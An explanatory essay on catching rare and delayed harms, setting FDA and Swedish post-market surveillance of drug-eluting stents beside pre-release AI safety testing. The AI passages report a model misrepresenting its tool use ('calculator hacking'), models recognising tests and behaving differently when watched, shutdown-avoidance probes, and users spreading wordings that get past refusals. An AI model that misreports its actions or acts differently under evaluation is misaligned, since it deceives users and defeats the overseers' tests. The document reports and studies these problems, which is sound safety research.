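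Forecasting rare failures from smaller tests works fairly well when the extrapolation is moderate. Jones and colleagues tried to elicit instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, the predicted risk of the worst question was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error. They also forecast whether models would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down, but only with artificial multiple-choice questions. A model's answers to those may not match what it does in real work.

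Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to about a thousandfold, but going from 1,000 test questions to a billion real ones requires a millionfold extrapolation. They expect the line to continue that far, and it may, but ten points are limited evidence. They also assume that real users ask the same kinds of question as the test and do not adapt when the model refuses. A developer has to name a behaviour before measuring it, so the method cannot find a harm that nobody has thought of.

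Several groups have since worked on measuring the small probabilities themselves. For most of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each answer to correct for how much less likely the original model was to produce it. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's internals, and they tested it only on single questions to small models. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partial answers that seem likely to end in failure. Such shortcuts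 are necessary because plain sampling is impractical for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026).

### Replaying real conversations

A test can also fail because its questions do not resemble real use, much as SIRIUS did not resemble ordinary practice. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to fix this at OpenAI. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted the bad replies to forecast how often they would occur in deployment. After release, the team counted again in real traffic to check the forecast.

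Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Most of their forecasts of how often each kind would occur were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast, for "calculator hacking", was 21 times too low. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. For the GPT-5.4 model, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous release. They did better in the more important cases, beating that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

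Williams and colleagues examined about 700,000 samples of real GPT-5.4 use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the rate of any new problem at one in 230,000. But they assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new problem only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new problems at once. These assumptions raised the limit to about one in 35,000, or more than 28,000 cases in a billion conversations. They accept that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

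Their sample had entry criteria too, which excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products built on the model. Each simulated conversation ended after one new reply. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments with longer simulations, but none of these tests could show how months of conversation affect a person.

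AI tests even have something like clopidogrel, a protection that is present in the test and disappears later. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tries out customer-service agents, AI systems that can take actions with software tools, in simulated conversations. Tools that could change anything return made-up responses, so real side effects go untested. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be worse, since it could do the very damage the test is meant to predict. (Nubank runs its simulations in batches of 100. One clean batch rules out only failures more common than 3%.)

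### One flaw, every user

The arithmetic works for stents because one patient's clot is largely independent of another's. Every Cypher stent had the same coating, which raised everyone's risk a little, but whether a patient had a clot also depended on their artery and medication. If the average risk of a clot is 0.6% a year, the yearly total among 100,000 patients will rarely differ from 600 by more than 50.

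A model's failures may not average out like this. Suppose one release in 100 has a flaw that spoils one conversation in a thousand. The average failure rate across all releases is then one in 100,000 conversations, or 10,000 in a billion. But if each release handled a billion conversations, the flawed one would produce a million failures and the other 99 would produce none.

A few thousand varied test conversations would probably expose that flaw, if the developer tested the right release. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, so testing GPT-5 would not have revealed it. Flaws are harder to find when they depend on a trigger missing from the test, such as a new tool or a news event that sends many people to the model with the same question. Even three million test conversations without a failure would then offer little reassurance, because none of them included the trigger. The shared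 design does let a developer change the model for everyone at once in many cases, which is impossible with stents already implanted in patients.

The way people use a model also changes after release. Someone who finds a wording that gets past the model's refusals can post it online, and the model may then receive that version thousands of times, even though the question was harmless as first worded. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during a single release than between successive releases. Changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this variation, but whatever the cause, a forecast made on release day goes out of date.

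A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem that stent trials do not have. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The tests are therefore easy to recognise, though this result does not show that the model behaved better in them. In tests designed to reveal misaligned behaviour, the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1% to 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use. Replayed conversations came much closer to the figures for real use, which is perhaps the best argument for using them.

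### Rare or delayed?

A harm can be classed as rare rather than delayed if ten times as many users on the first day would have exposed it. By this test, very late stent clots are delayed, while most of the failures in the forecasting studies are rare, because a bad answer exists as soon as the model has written it. Calculator hacking and dangerous chemical instructions may take weeks to be noticed, but only because few conversations produce them or nobody is checking.

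Some AI harms are probably delayed. A model's programming mistake can sit in a company's software until an attacker finds it, and a person may come to depend on a chatbot over many months. Williams and colleagues tracked "emotional reliance" as one of their categories, and their grader found it in about 32 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, three times the forecast. A grader can judge a reply as soon as the model writes it, but researchers would have to follow people who receive hundreds of such replies to find out whether they are worse off a year later.

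Bad replies of this kind could still serve as an early warning if someone establishes what they lead to. Cypher's approval file also contained a possible warning. Doctors examined 80 Cypher patients with ultrasound and found that in seven of them, a gap had opened between the stent and the artery wall some time after the procedure. None of the 61 bare-metal patients had one. The FDA noted that the gaps had caused no clinical harm, but it based that on only a year of follow-up in SIRIUS.

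Delayed harm from AI would be harder to trace than a late clot. A stent stays in the artery, where doctors can examine it years later. The four releases that Williams and colleagues studied came out between August 2025 and March 2026, so a person harmed over a year of conversations might have used several different models.

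## What regulators required of stent makers

When the FDA approved the Cypher stent in April 2003, its approval statement in the *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database described the outcome for patients beyond 12 months as "unknown at present". As conditions of approval, the agency required Cordis to enrol 2,000 patients in a registry and, according to the FDA's safety summary, to keep following the patients from its three earlier studies for five years. The FDA therefore required registries well before the alarm over late clots, and it responded to the alarm by asking for larger and longer ones.

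In its letter to doctors, Cordis (2003) called the registry one of its "previous commitments" and said the registry would start in July, more than two months after approval. The registry settled the question of early clots, but Cordis followed the patients for only twelve months. A second year of follow-up would have helped a little. At the rate in Bern and Rotterdam, about 12 of the 2,000 patients would have had a clot that year, a count compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 1%. The FDA had the registry's 30-day results by mid-October 2004, so all the patients would have reached the two-year mark by September 2006, the month of the Barcelona meeting. But the registry had no patients with bare-metal stents, so even with two years of data, nobody could have told how many clots the drug coating had caused.

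The five-year follow-up of the trial patients was more useful because half of the SIRIUS patients had bare-metal stents. Cordis was still following both groups after four years, so Stone and colleagues could compare them.

The FDA's advisers endorsed a longer registry for Taxus before anyone had raised the alarm. The Gray Sheet's *Taxus Breezes Through Panel On Cypher Drag, Possibly Raising Data Bar* describes a five-year study of 2,000 patients, which Boston Scientific itself had proposed. The company planned to monitor more than 3,500 people, including patients from the trials, according to The Gray Sheet's *Cordis Parries Taxus Approval Thrust With REALITY Procedure Success Data*.

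### Approval as a lever

The FDA can require further studies of a stent after approving it because a company needs the agency's permission to sell one. Drug-eluting stents belong to class III, the FDA's highest-risk category of device, so the manufacturer must show reasonable assurance that a stent is safe and effective before selling it. Federal regulations let the FDA attach conditions to the approval, including further studies and regular clinical reports.

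The FDA has the most leverage just before approval, when the company badly wants a decision and has few sales to protect. Afterwards, the agency can still withdraw approval if the company neglects its post-approval study, but that would also take the stent away from doctors who rely on it. This makes the threat hard to carry out over a late report or a few hundred missing patients.

Manufacturers also have a separate duty to report harm, whether or not the FDA has ordered a study. In its March 2008 draft guidance for stent makers, the FDA's *Coronary Drug-Eluting Stents* (2008), the agency restates the rule. A manufacturer must report any event that reasonably suggests its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It doesn't need proof. An injury is serious if it threatens life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. Manufacturers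 must also report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, and for long-term implants the FDA treats any malfunction as reportable. (Hospitals have a narrower duty of their own.)

A late clot that causes a heart attack meets this definition, but the manufacturer's duty to report begins only when it learns of the event. If a patient has a heart attack two years after the procedure and the hospital never contacts the company, the company has nothing to report. In a required study, by contrast, someone telephones the patient every year to ask about such events.

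### The 2008 draft guidance

Fifteen months after its panel of outside experts met in December 2006, the FDA published draft guidance on what stent makers should do before approval and for five years afterwards.

Under the FDA's draft, a company should normally run a randomised trial before approval. The FDA moved the main comparison from nine months after implantation to twelve. It also wanted two-year results for "a substantial proportion" of patients by the time the company applied. Farb and Boam, explaining the draft in Cardiac Interventions Today, described this as 18 to 24 months of data on enough patients to reveal problems that begin when people stop taking their second anti-clotting drug. Everyone in the trial should agree at the outset to five years of yearly follow-up, preferably by a visit but at least by telephone.

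The recommended measure combined repeat procedures on the same narrowing, heart attacks traced to the treated artery, and deaths from heart disease. The FDA conceded that these outcomes are not equally important. It accepted the combination because a trial that measured only deaths would need tens of thousands of patients.

By 2008, a company could test its new stent against an approved drug-eluting stent and show only that it was not much worse. The FDA warned that this could lead to "outcome drift". Suppose each new stent could have a failure rate up to three percentage points above its predecessor's. In the SIRIUS trial, the Cypher stent spared about 15 in every 100 patients a repeat procedure, so five successive generations could erase that benefit without any of them failing a test. The FDA therefore wanted the permitted difference to be small enough that a stent no better than bare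 metal could not pass. AI developers who judge each model only against the previous release run the same risk.

The FDA wanted the company to run a large new study after approval. The study should measure how often clots form after the first year, and compare heart attacks and deaths from heart disease with those among patients who received the control stent in the original trial. Hospitals should enrol patients consecutively, so that doctors could not pick the healthier ones. The FDA also wanted a broad mix of hospitals, since a stent may do worse outside the large teaching centres. If the clot rate levelled off or fell, the company might stop before five years. If it kept rising, the FDA could ask for longer follow-up or a change to the label.

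The draft lists about thirty subgroups for separate reporting, including women, patients over 65, people with diabetes or failing kidneys, and those with overlapping stents or narrowings where an artery branches. The FDA expected many patients to fall outside the approved uses and asked companies to analyse them separately. For each patient with a clot, the company should also record the stent's dimensions, which anti-clotting drugs the patient had received and whether the patient had stopped taking them. Much of the evidence in 2006 had not included whether patients had stopped taking the drugs.

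The draft also addressed delays in starting studies. When the FDA approved a study plan only on the day it approved the stent, enrolment began months late because each hospital's ethics board still had to review the plan, and some boards could not see why anyone would study a product already on sale. The FDA therefore offered to approve the plan earlier, once it had concluded that it would approve the stent and only minor matters such as labelling remained. Hospitals could then finish their reviews and enrol a limited number of patients before sales began. This was the first device guidance to recommend such an early start, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Pushes Faster Post-Approval Study Starts In Drug-Eluting Stent Guidance*, although FDA officials had already promoted the idea with Taxus.

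### A ceiling of 1% a year

The draft is most exact about the clot rate. For patients treated within the approved uses, the company should show that the upper 95% confidence bound on the rate is no more than 1% in each year from the second to the fifth. The rate observed in the study therefore has to be far enough below 1%, in enough patients, to make a true rate above 1% implausible.

With the normal approximation, a study of n patients that observes a rate p passes if:

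p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n) ≤ 0.01

The value 1.645 is the point on the normal distribution with 5% above it. Rearranging the formula gives the number of patients:

n ≥ 1.645² × p(1 − p) ÷ (0.01 − p)²

The study needs about 1,000 patients if 0.6% of them have a clot during the year, and about 5,400 if 0.8% do. The higher rate halves the gap between the observed rate and the ceiling, and the number of patients needed depends on the square of that gap.

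These figures are minimums because the approximation is poor when a study records only a few clots. Six clots among 1,000 patients, a rate of 0.6%, give an exact upper bound of about 1.2%, which would fail. At that rate, a study would need roughly 1,800 patients to pass under the exact calculation.

The FDA also wanted at least an 80% chance that the study would pass. A stent with a true rate of 0.6% will show a higher rate in some studies by chance, and allowing for this raises the two approximate figures to about 2,600 and 13,000. If the 80% applies to each year separately and the yearly results are independent, a study of that size has about a 41% chance of passing all four years. Patients also drop out, and those treated outside the approved uses do not count towards the test. If 60% of a study's patients are treated outside those uses, a company that needs 2,600 eligible patients must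 enrol 6,500. Farb and Boam suggested adding patients from the company's earlier trials, which could reduce that number.

It is less clear that 1% was the right ceiling. The steady clotting rate of 0.6% a year in Bern and Rotterdam had alarmed cardiologists, yet a stent with that rate would pass if the study were large enough, even if a bare-metal stent had a rate of 0.2%, a third as high. The test limits how many patients are harmed without showing whether another stent would harm fewer. The FDA did ask for a comparison of deaths and heart attacks, but the control could be another drug-eluting stent with the same weakness.

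### A draft that stayed a draft

The notice in the Federal Register (2008) explains that the guidance, even once final, would represent the agency's thinking but would not bind the FDA or the public, and that companies could propose other approaches. Farb and Boam expected a final version by early 2009. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Previews Final Drug-Eluting Stent Guidance* (2008) reported that in October 2008 officials described several changes planned for it.

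Ten years later, the FDA had still not finalized its 2008 draft guidance. In a September 2018 notice, *Coronary Drug-Eluting Stents*, the agency reopened the draft for comment and said it intended to issue revised drafts. MedTech Dive described the guidance as part of a backlog of unfinished device guidance, even though industry groups had broadly welcomed the draft in 2008.

Draft guidance could still influence manufacturers because the FDA decided whether to approve their stents. Any study the agency wrote into an approval order became a requirement, whatever the status of the guidance. The drawback of this flexibility was that each company could negotiate different terms.

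### Endeavor and XIENCE V

The FDA's advisers reviewed Medtronic's Endeavor stent while the agency was still working out its new approach, and the FDA approved it in February 2008. BioWorld, a trade publication, reported that Medtronic presented data on more than 2,200 patients and had followed nearly 1,300 of them for over two years. The figure for Cypher had been 150. The advisers unanimously recommended approval, on condition that Medtronic enrol 5,000 patients and follow them for five years to look for very late clots.

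They recommended a registry of Endeavor patients only. William Maisel, who had chaired the December 2006 panel, told the meeting it would be better to follow patients with other drug-eluting stents at the same time, for a total of up to 10,000. That would have shown whether Endeavor clotted more or less often than its competitors. He thought comparing Endeavor with bare-metal stents was a little like comparing apples with oranges.

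The FDA approved Abbott's XIENCE V, which releases everolimus, a chemical relative of sirolimus, in July 2008. Abbott's required study, XIENCE V USA, started with about 5,000 patients and later added about 3,000. The table compares this study with the plans for the earlier stents.

| Stent | FDA approval | New patients to enrol | Planned follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypher | April 2003 | 2,000 | 12 months |
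| Taxus | March 2004 | 2,000 | 5 years |
| Endeavor | February 2008 | 5,000 (advisers' recommendation) | 5 years |
| XIENCE V | July 2008 | 5,062, later 8,061 | 1 year for all, 4 years for most of the first group |

Naidu, Krucoff and colleagues (2012), in *Contemporary incidence and predictors of stent thrombosis*, reported one-year results for all 8,061 patients. The clot rate was 0.80%, and about 61% of the patients had received the stent outside its approved uses. The stent's instructions for doctors, *The XIENCE V and XIENCE nano Everolimus Eluting Coronary Stent Systems* (2015), give slightly different figures, with 8,040 patients at 191 American hospitals and a rate of 0.81%. They also show that Abbott departed from the draft by following patients for four years instead of five and testing the yearly clot rate against a ceiling of 1.5% instead of 1%. The higher ceiling is defensible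 because Abbott applied it to all patients, not only those treated within the approved uses.

The stent would probably have met the stricter ceiling anyway. From the end of the first year to the end of the fourth, 22 of 4,032 patients (0.55%) had a clot. Even if all 22 clots had formed in the same year, the upper bound for that year would have been about 0.8%. If they were spread evenly, the rate was less than 0.2% a year, under a third of the rate in Bern and Rotterdam. Abbott's rate was lower even though its researchers also counted probable clots, while the two hospitals counted only confirmed ones.

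The study also shows the value of long follow-up. Hermiller, Rutledge and colleagues reported in *Sustained low clinical event rates in real-world patients* that only 0.06% of patients, about three people, had a clot in the second year. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the other 19 or so very late clots came in the third and fourth years. The numbers are small, but a study that ended after two years would have given too favourable a picture.

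Retention was good at first. *A new era of prospective real-world safety evaluation* reports that 98.1% of the original participants remained at one year, and Hermiller and colleagues report 96.4% at two. By four years, retention had fallen to 87.7%, or 4,405 of 5,020 patients, which left 615 without complete follow-up. If just 22 of those 615 had an unrecorded clot, the number of very late clots would double. There is no particular reason to think that happened, but losing patients can easily distort the results of a study of rare harms.

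Clot rates differed among the subgroups that the FDA had asked about. After four years, 0.70% of patients treated roughly within the approved uses had had a clot, compared with 3.4% (15 of 443) of people with diabetes who took insulin. Naidu and colleagues also found that patients who interrupted their anti-clotting drugs within the first 30 days had almost nine times the risk of a clot (confidence interval 2.7 to 28).

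XIENCE V USA had no comparison group, so Abbott's researchers checked its data against the company's randomised trials. If hospitals in the registry were missing heart attacks, the registry should have recorded fewer of them than the trials did among similar patients. In both groups, 6.2% had a heart attack or died of heart disease within a year. This match is reassuring, but the check covered only registry patients whose hospitals had taken blood tests for heart damage soon after the procedure.

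In the trials, 0.8% of patients with XIENCE V had a clot over three years, compared with 1.8% of those with Taxus. A registry that covered only one product could not have shown that difference.

### The trial that a registry could not replace

Doctors still did not know how long patients should take the second anti-clotting drug. Registries could not settle this, because patients who stop early differ from those who continue. Some stop because they are bleeding or need surgery, which can affect their health more than stopping the drug does. Farb told McCarty (2008), a trade journalist, that there was little choice but to run a randomised trial, even though frightened patients might refuse to take part.

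The FDA asked the stent manufacturers to study the question, according to DAIC (2014), a cardiology magazine. The Harvard Clinical Research Institute ran the resulting Dual Antiplatelet Therapy (DAPT) trial. *Rationale and design of the dual antiplatelet therapy study* (Mauri, Kereiakes and colleagues, 2010) describes the plan. Every patient would take aspirin and a second drug for twelve months. Those who had no heart attack, stroke, repeat procedure or significant bleeding during that time would then take aspirin with either the second drug or a placebo for another 18 months.

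The DAPT trial enrolled 22,866 patients with drug-eluting stents, according to Cardiac Interventions Today's *DAPT Study Supports Safety and Effectiveness of Extended Therapy After Stent Implantation*. Only 9,961 entered the randomised part, which excluded people who had not taken their drugs reliably. The trial therefore tested longer treatment on patients who had already tolerated a year of it.

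Longer treatment reduced clots from 1.4% of patients on the placebo to 0.4% of those on the drug, according to *The dogma of aspirin*, a review of anti-clotting treatment. Heart attacks fell from 4.1% to 2.1%. But moderate or severe bleeding rose from 1.6% to 2.5%, as Mauri and colleagues reported in 2014 in *Twelve or 30 months of dual antiplatelet therapy after drug-eluting stents*. For every 1,000 patients, continuing the drug prevented clots in about ten and caused moderate or severe bleeding in about nine.

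Patients who continued the drug also died more often, 2.0% against 1.5%, or roughly 100 people against 74. The difference was on the border of statistical significance (p = 0.05). It came mainly from causes other than heart disease, and cancer deaths, about 31 against 14, accounted for more than half of it. Eighteen months is a short time for a drug to cause a fatal cancer, so some of this may be chance. Deaths from bleeding, about 11 against three, are easier to attribute to the treatment. A later analysis of ten trials, *Duration of dual antiplatelet therapy after drug-eluting stent implantation*, also found fewer clots but more major bleeding and more deaths when treatment lasted beyond a year.

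The results appeared eight years after the panel had discussed the problem, when doctors were already switching from paclitaxel stents to newer ones. According to NEJM Journal Watch, longer treatment cut the risk of the trial's main harmful events by 48% in patients with paclitaxel stents, but by only 11% in those with the newer everolimus stents. The trial therefore provided good evidence about the older stents but left more uncertainty about the newer ones.

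### Who paid

The companies financed most of this work. Cordis ran its own registry, and Abbott was responsible for XIENCE V USA. Eight device and drug manufacturers and some other funders paid for the DAPT trial. McCarty reported that the trial was expected to cost about $100 million for up to 20,000 patients, or roughly $5,000 each.

Industry money also gave the companies some influence over which questions researchers could study. Earlier in 2008, Mitchell Krucoff of Duke University had proposed CODA, another trial of anti-clotting treatment. No company supported it, because the companies thought its design would reveal too little about the safety of their stents or the effect of treatment on late clots. That objection may have been scientifically sound, but a manufacturer also has little reason to pay for a study that could show a competitor's stent to be safer, and the advisers did not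 make Maisel's comparison registry a condition for Endeavor.

Stent makers could save money by combining required studies. The last 3,000 or so patients in XIENCE V USA joined as part of the DAPT trial, and 868 of them were randomised, so the same hospitals and records served both the registry and the trial.

### What changed on the label

Doctors learned of the risk partly through the label, the official instructions that come with the stent. In June 2005, more than a year before the panel met, Cordis changed the label on its Cypher stent to explain the danger of stopping anti-clotting drugs early, according to beudamed's *P020026 S013*, a copy of an FDA database entry.

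After the panel, the FDA had both manufacturers add the professional guidelines to their labels. These set a minimum of three months of clopidogrel with Cypher and six with Taxus. Abbott's 2015 instructions for XIENCE V contain the warning the panel wanted about off-label use, including a possible increase in clots and deaths. They also advise doctors to think carefully before choosing a drug-eluting stent for someone who may soon need surgery, the reason McFadden's four patients had stopped taking their drugs.

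A label warning costs far less than a registry and reaches doctors sooner, but it produces no data. It also works only if doctors follow it, and most patients in XIENCE V USA received the stent outside its approved uses.

### Japan and Europe

When drug-eluting stents arrived, Japanese law required manufacturers of new devices to collect data on ordinary use for a set period after approval. The health ministry then re-examined whether the device was safe and effective. In 2014 a similar procedure, the "use-results evaluation", replaced re-examination for devices that the ministry selects. The United States sets no date on which a stent must qualify again. Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences reprinted the FDA's unfinished draft in a report, alongside the ministry's own notice on applications for coronary stents.

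In the European Union, stent makers obtain a certificate from a notified body rather than approval from a central agency. National governments designate these bodies to assess products, and manufacturers pay them for the work. From 2010, Directive 2007/47/EC required companies to plan clinical follow-up after sale or justify its absence. Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since 2021, also requires makers of high-risk implants to update their follow-up report at least once a year. But it sets no ceiling on the clot rate and no minimum number of patients for a stent study, so the study's size depends largely on what the company proposes and the notified body accepts.

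## How the Swedish registry raised an alarm and then withdrew it

Unlike most of the studies that the FDA required, the Swedish registry SCAAR covered both drug-eluting and bare-metal stents. Its researchers alarmed the FDA's panel with their figures on late deaths. Nine months later, in September 2007, they added another year's patients and announced that they no longer saw an increase.

### How SCAAR collects its records

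Doctors fill in the SCAAR record on a web page in the catheter laboratory, according to *The SCAAR-scare in perspective*, a 2009 review by registry researchers James, Wallentin and Lagerqvist. The software also turns these entries into a procedure report for the hospital, which gives doctors a practical reason to complete them. Close to 100% of patients enter the registry.

When a patient returns for another X-ray examination, the software lists every stent the patient has received in Sweden, with its date, hospital, name and size. The doctor must then answer a question about renewed narrowing and record any clot, even if the patient came back for another reason, according to SCAAR's methods page.

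The coverage is not perfect. One small hospital, in Skövde, did not enter its later X-ray examinations until the end of 2007. Clots found there would have been missing from the data, making its stents look safer than they were, so the registry excludes the hospital's earlier stents from its published comparisons.

Researchers learn of deaths and heart attacks without contacting the patients. James, Stenestrand and colleagues (2009), in *Long-Term Safety and Efficacy of Drug-Eluting versus Bare-Metal Stents in Sweden*, describe how this works. A unit of the National Board of Health and Welfare looked up the patients' identity numbers in the population register, which gave the date of any death, and in the register of hospital discharges, where diagnosis codes identify heart attacks. A patient who moved to the other end of the country stayed in the study. (Abbott's XIENCE V study, by comparison,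 had lost 12% of its patients by the fourth year.)

Swedish law does not require written consent for any of this. Hospitals tell patients about the registry, and *Real‐World Usage of a Paclitaxel‐Coated Balloon With Urea*, a recent study of another device, notes that they can opt out. A registry that required written consent first would probably miss some of the patients who arrive during a heart attack, and these patients are among the most likely to die.

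Since 2001, monitors have checked 20 randomly chosen procedures per hospital each year, comparing 50 registry entries per procedure with the hospital's records. More than 95% of the entries agree. *Long-term prognosis after coronary bifurcation PCI*, which also draws on the registry, gives the current number checked as 30 to 40 patients per hospital. These checks should catch typing errors and careless answers, but would not reveal facts that the hospital never wrote down, such as whether a patient kept taking clopidogrel after going home.

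SCAAR receives only public funding. No stent manufacturer had a role in the 2009 study, but two of its eight authors had received lecture or consulting fees from device or drug companies.

### Comparing patients whom nobody randomised

James, Stenestrand and colleagues found that Swedish patients with bare-metal stents were older, more often had cancer, and were much more likely to be having a major heart attack. Patients with drug-eluting stents tended to have narrower arteries and longer stents, which raise the risk of restenosis.

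Differences like these can make one stent look safer than another when both are equally safe. Suppose there are 10,000 frail patients, of whom 10% die with either kind of stent, and 10,000 healthier ones, of whom 4% die with either kind. Doctors give drug-eluting stents to 20% of the frail patients and 60% of the healthier ones, and bare-metal stents to the rest. In total, 440 of the 8,000 patients with drug-eluting stents die, or 5.5%, against 960 of the 12,000 with bare-metal stents, or 8%. Drug-eluting stents appear to reduce deaths by almost a third, although they have no effect on deaths in this example. Statisticians call it confounding when the reasons for choosing a product also affect the outcome.

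In this example, researchers need only compare frail patients with frail patients and healthy patients with healthy patients. But if they grouped patients by dozens of characteristics, each group would contain only a handful of people. Researchers therefore often combine the characteristics into a single number, the propensity score, which is the probability that a patient with those characteristics would receive a drug-eluting stent. They estimate it from the registry's records of who received which stent.

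If the score is accurate, patients who share it have on average the same mix of recorded characteristics, whichever stent they received, although any two patients with a score of 0.3 may have quite different illnesses. The Swedish researchers compared death rates between the two stents while holding the score constant. They also checked that the adjustment had made the groups similar in every characteristic they had planned to use.

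The score cannot balance anything that doctors did not record. If they avoided drug-eluting stents in patients who seemed too confused to take their pills reliably, and nobody entered the confusion, the comparison would still be unfair. (A comparison of harm among the users of two AI models would have the same problem, because people and companies also choose a model for a reason.)

The researchers also split the follow-up at six months, a method called landmark analysis. They compared the two groups up to that date, then compared the remaining patients from that date onwards. Without this split, a product that helps early and harms late can look harmless on average. *Long-term outcomes with drug-eluting stents versus bare-metal stents in Sweden* (Lagerqvist, James and colleagues, 2007) found no significant difference in deaths and heart attacks combined over three years. In the first six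 months, patients with drug-eluting stents had 13.4 fewer of these events per 1,000 patients, before adjustment. After that they had 12.7 more per 1,000 each year, which would have cancelled the early advantage in a little over a year.

Landmark analysis also has a weakness, because the comparison after the landmark includes only patients who survived to that point. If doctors give bare-metal stents to frailer patients and many of them die early, the remaining bare-metal patients will be a healthier group. The drug-eluting stent will then look worse in that comparison even if it caused no harm.

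### The result of 2007

Lagerqvist and colleagues studied all the Swedish patients with complete records who received stents in 2003 and 2004, 6,033 with drug-eluting stents and 13,738 with bare-metal stents. During up to three years of follow-up, 1,424 patients died. After the first six months, the adjusted risk of death was 1.32 times as high with drug-eluting stents (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.57), or about five extra deaths per 1,000 patients a year. If the stents were equally safe and the adjustment perfect, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 600. The two groups had almost the same death rate in the first six months, so the early deaths of frail patients do not explain the later difference.

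The Swedish increase of five deaths per 1,000 patients a year is also larger than late clots could easily cause. At the clot rate in Bern and Rotterdam, with 20% to 40% of clots fatal, late clots would cause one or two deaths per 1,000 patients a year. The lower end of the Swedish confidence interval corresponds to just under two extra deaths, so the figures are compatible if the true increase was well below the estimated 32%. Doctors may also have missed many fatal clots. But the size of the increase was a reason for caution from the start.

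The researchers advised doctors not to use drug-eluting stents indiscriminately until large randomised trials had ruled out a long-term risk.

### More patients, and a different answer

The team presented its new analysis in Vienna at the 2007 congress of the European Society of Cardiology. The society's announcement, *Long term follow up of additional Swedish registry data* (2007), reported that the increase in deaths had affected only patients treated in the first years after the stents came on the market. Patrick Serruys, whom the congress had asked to comment, called the reversal "the Swedish yo-yo". A fuller analysis, which added patients from 2006, appeared in 2009.

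The table gives the relative risk of death with drug-eluting stents in each analysis. A figure above 1 means more deaths than with bare-metal stents.

| Patients treated in | Follow-up | First six months | After six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–2004, as published in 2007 | 1–3 years | 1.03 (0.84–1.26) | 1.32 (1.11–1.57) |
| 2003–2004, followed for longer | 3–5 years | 0.98 (0.81–1.18) | 1.17 (1.04–1.31) |
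| 2003–2006 | 1–5 years | 0.82 (0.73–0.92) | 1.06 (0.97–1.17) |
| 2003–2006, one stent only | 1–5 years | 0.76 (0.64–0.91) | 1.08 (0.94–1.24) |

Longer follow-up did not make the excess disappear. Patients treated in 2003 and 2004 still had a significantly higher death rate after six months if they had drug-eluting stents, but the gap had stopped widening. The two estimates and their intervals allow a rough calculation of what the additional years contributed by themselves, which comes to a relative risk of about 1.06, with an interval from 0.91 to 1.24. (It is rough partly because the second analysis included about 1,700 more patients, after the team had filled in missing records.)

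The larger change came from adding patients treated in 2005 and 2006. James, Stenestrand and colleagues also analysed each year separately, counting deaths and heart attacks together in patients with a single stent. Only patients treated in 2003 had a significantly higher combined rate with drug-eluting stents after six months.

Everyone's follow-up ended in December 2007, so patients treated in 2006 had only six to eighteen months of follow-up after the landmark. They added many people to the analysis but little information about late harm. Patients treated in 2004 are better evidence, because they had at least three years of follow-up and their rates were still similar with both types of stent.

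The excess of clots persisted. Between March 2005 and the end of 2007, Swedish doctors implanted about 65,000 stents and had reported clots in 747 of them by February 2008. After the first six months, the clot rate was 2.15 times as high with drug-eluting stents as with bare-metal stents (1.46 to 3.18). Late heart attacks were also 16% more common (3% to 32%) in patients with one drug-eluting stent.

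Late clots could double without a detectable increase in deaths. The European Society of Cardiology put the continuing clot risk with drug-eluting stents at about 0.5% of patients a year, so a risk 2.15 times lower with bare-metal stents would be 0.23%. If the same share of the extra clots are fatal, they cause roughly one death per 1,000 patients a year or slightly fewer. The 2007 figures suggest that about 16 per 1,000 bare-metal patients were dying each year from all causes. The extra clots would therefore raise the death rate by 3% to 7%. That is a ratio of 1.03 to 1.07, well inside the interval from 0.97 to 1.17, so the registry could not have detected the increase even with nearly 48,000 patients.

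James, Stenestrand and colleagues suggest that drug-eluting stents may also have prevented some deaths by sparing patients repeat procedures, which would further hide the effect of the clots. This is possible, but SCAAR cannot confirm it because a diagnosis code shows that a patient had a heart attack, but not which artery or stent was responsible.

### Why the excess disappeared

The researchers first suggested that better statistical adjustment explained part of the change. For patients with a single stent, they could now also account for stent size and the position and type of the narrowing. But this cannot explain much of the change, because the late relative risk of death was 1.06 among all the patients from 2003 to 2006 with the less detailed adjustment and 1.08 with the more detailed one.

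Changes in who received which stent are a more plausible explanation. The share of patients stented for a major heart attack rose from under 20% in 2003 to 30% in 2006, and it rose more in the bare-metal group. If the propensity score did not fully capture how ill these patients were, bare-metal stents would have looked worse each year compared with drug-eluting stents.

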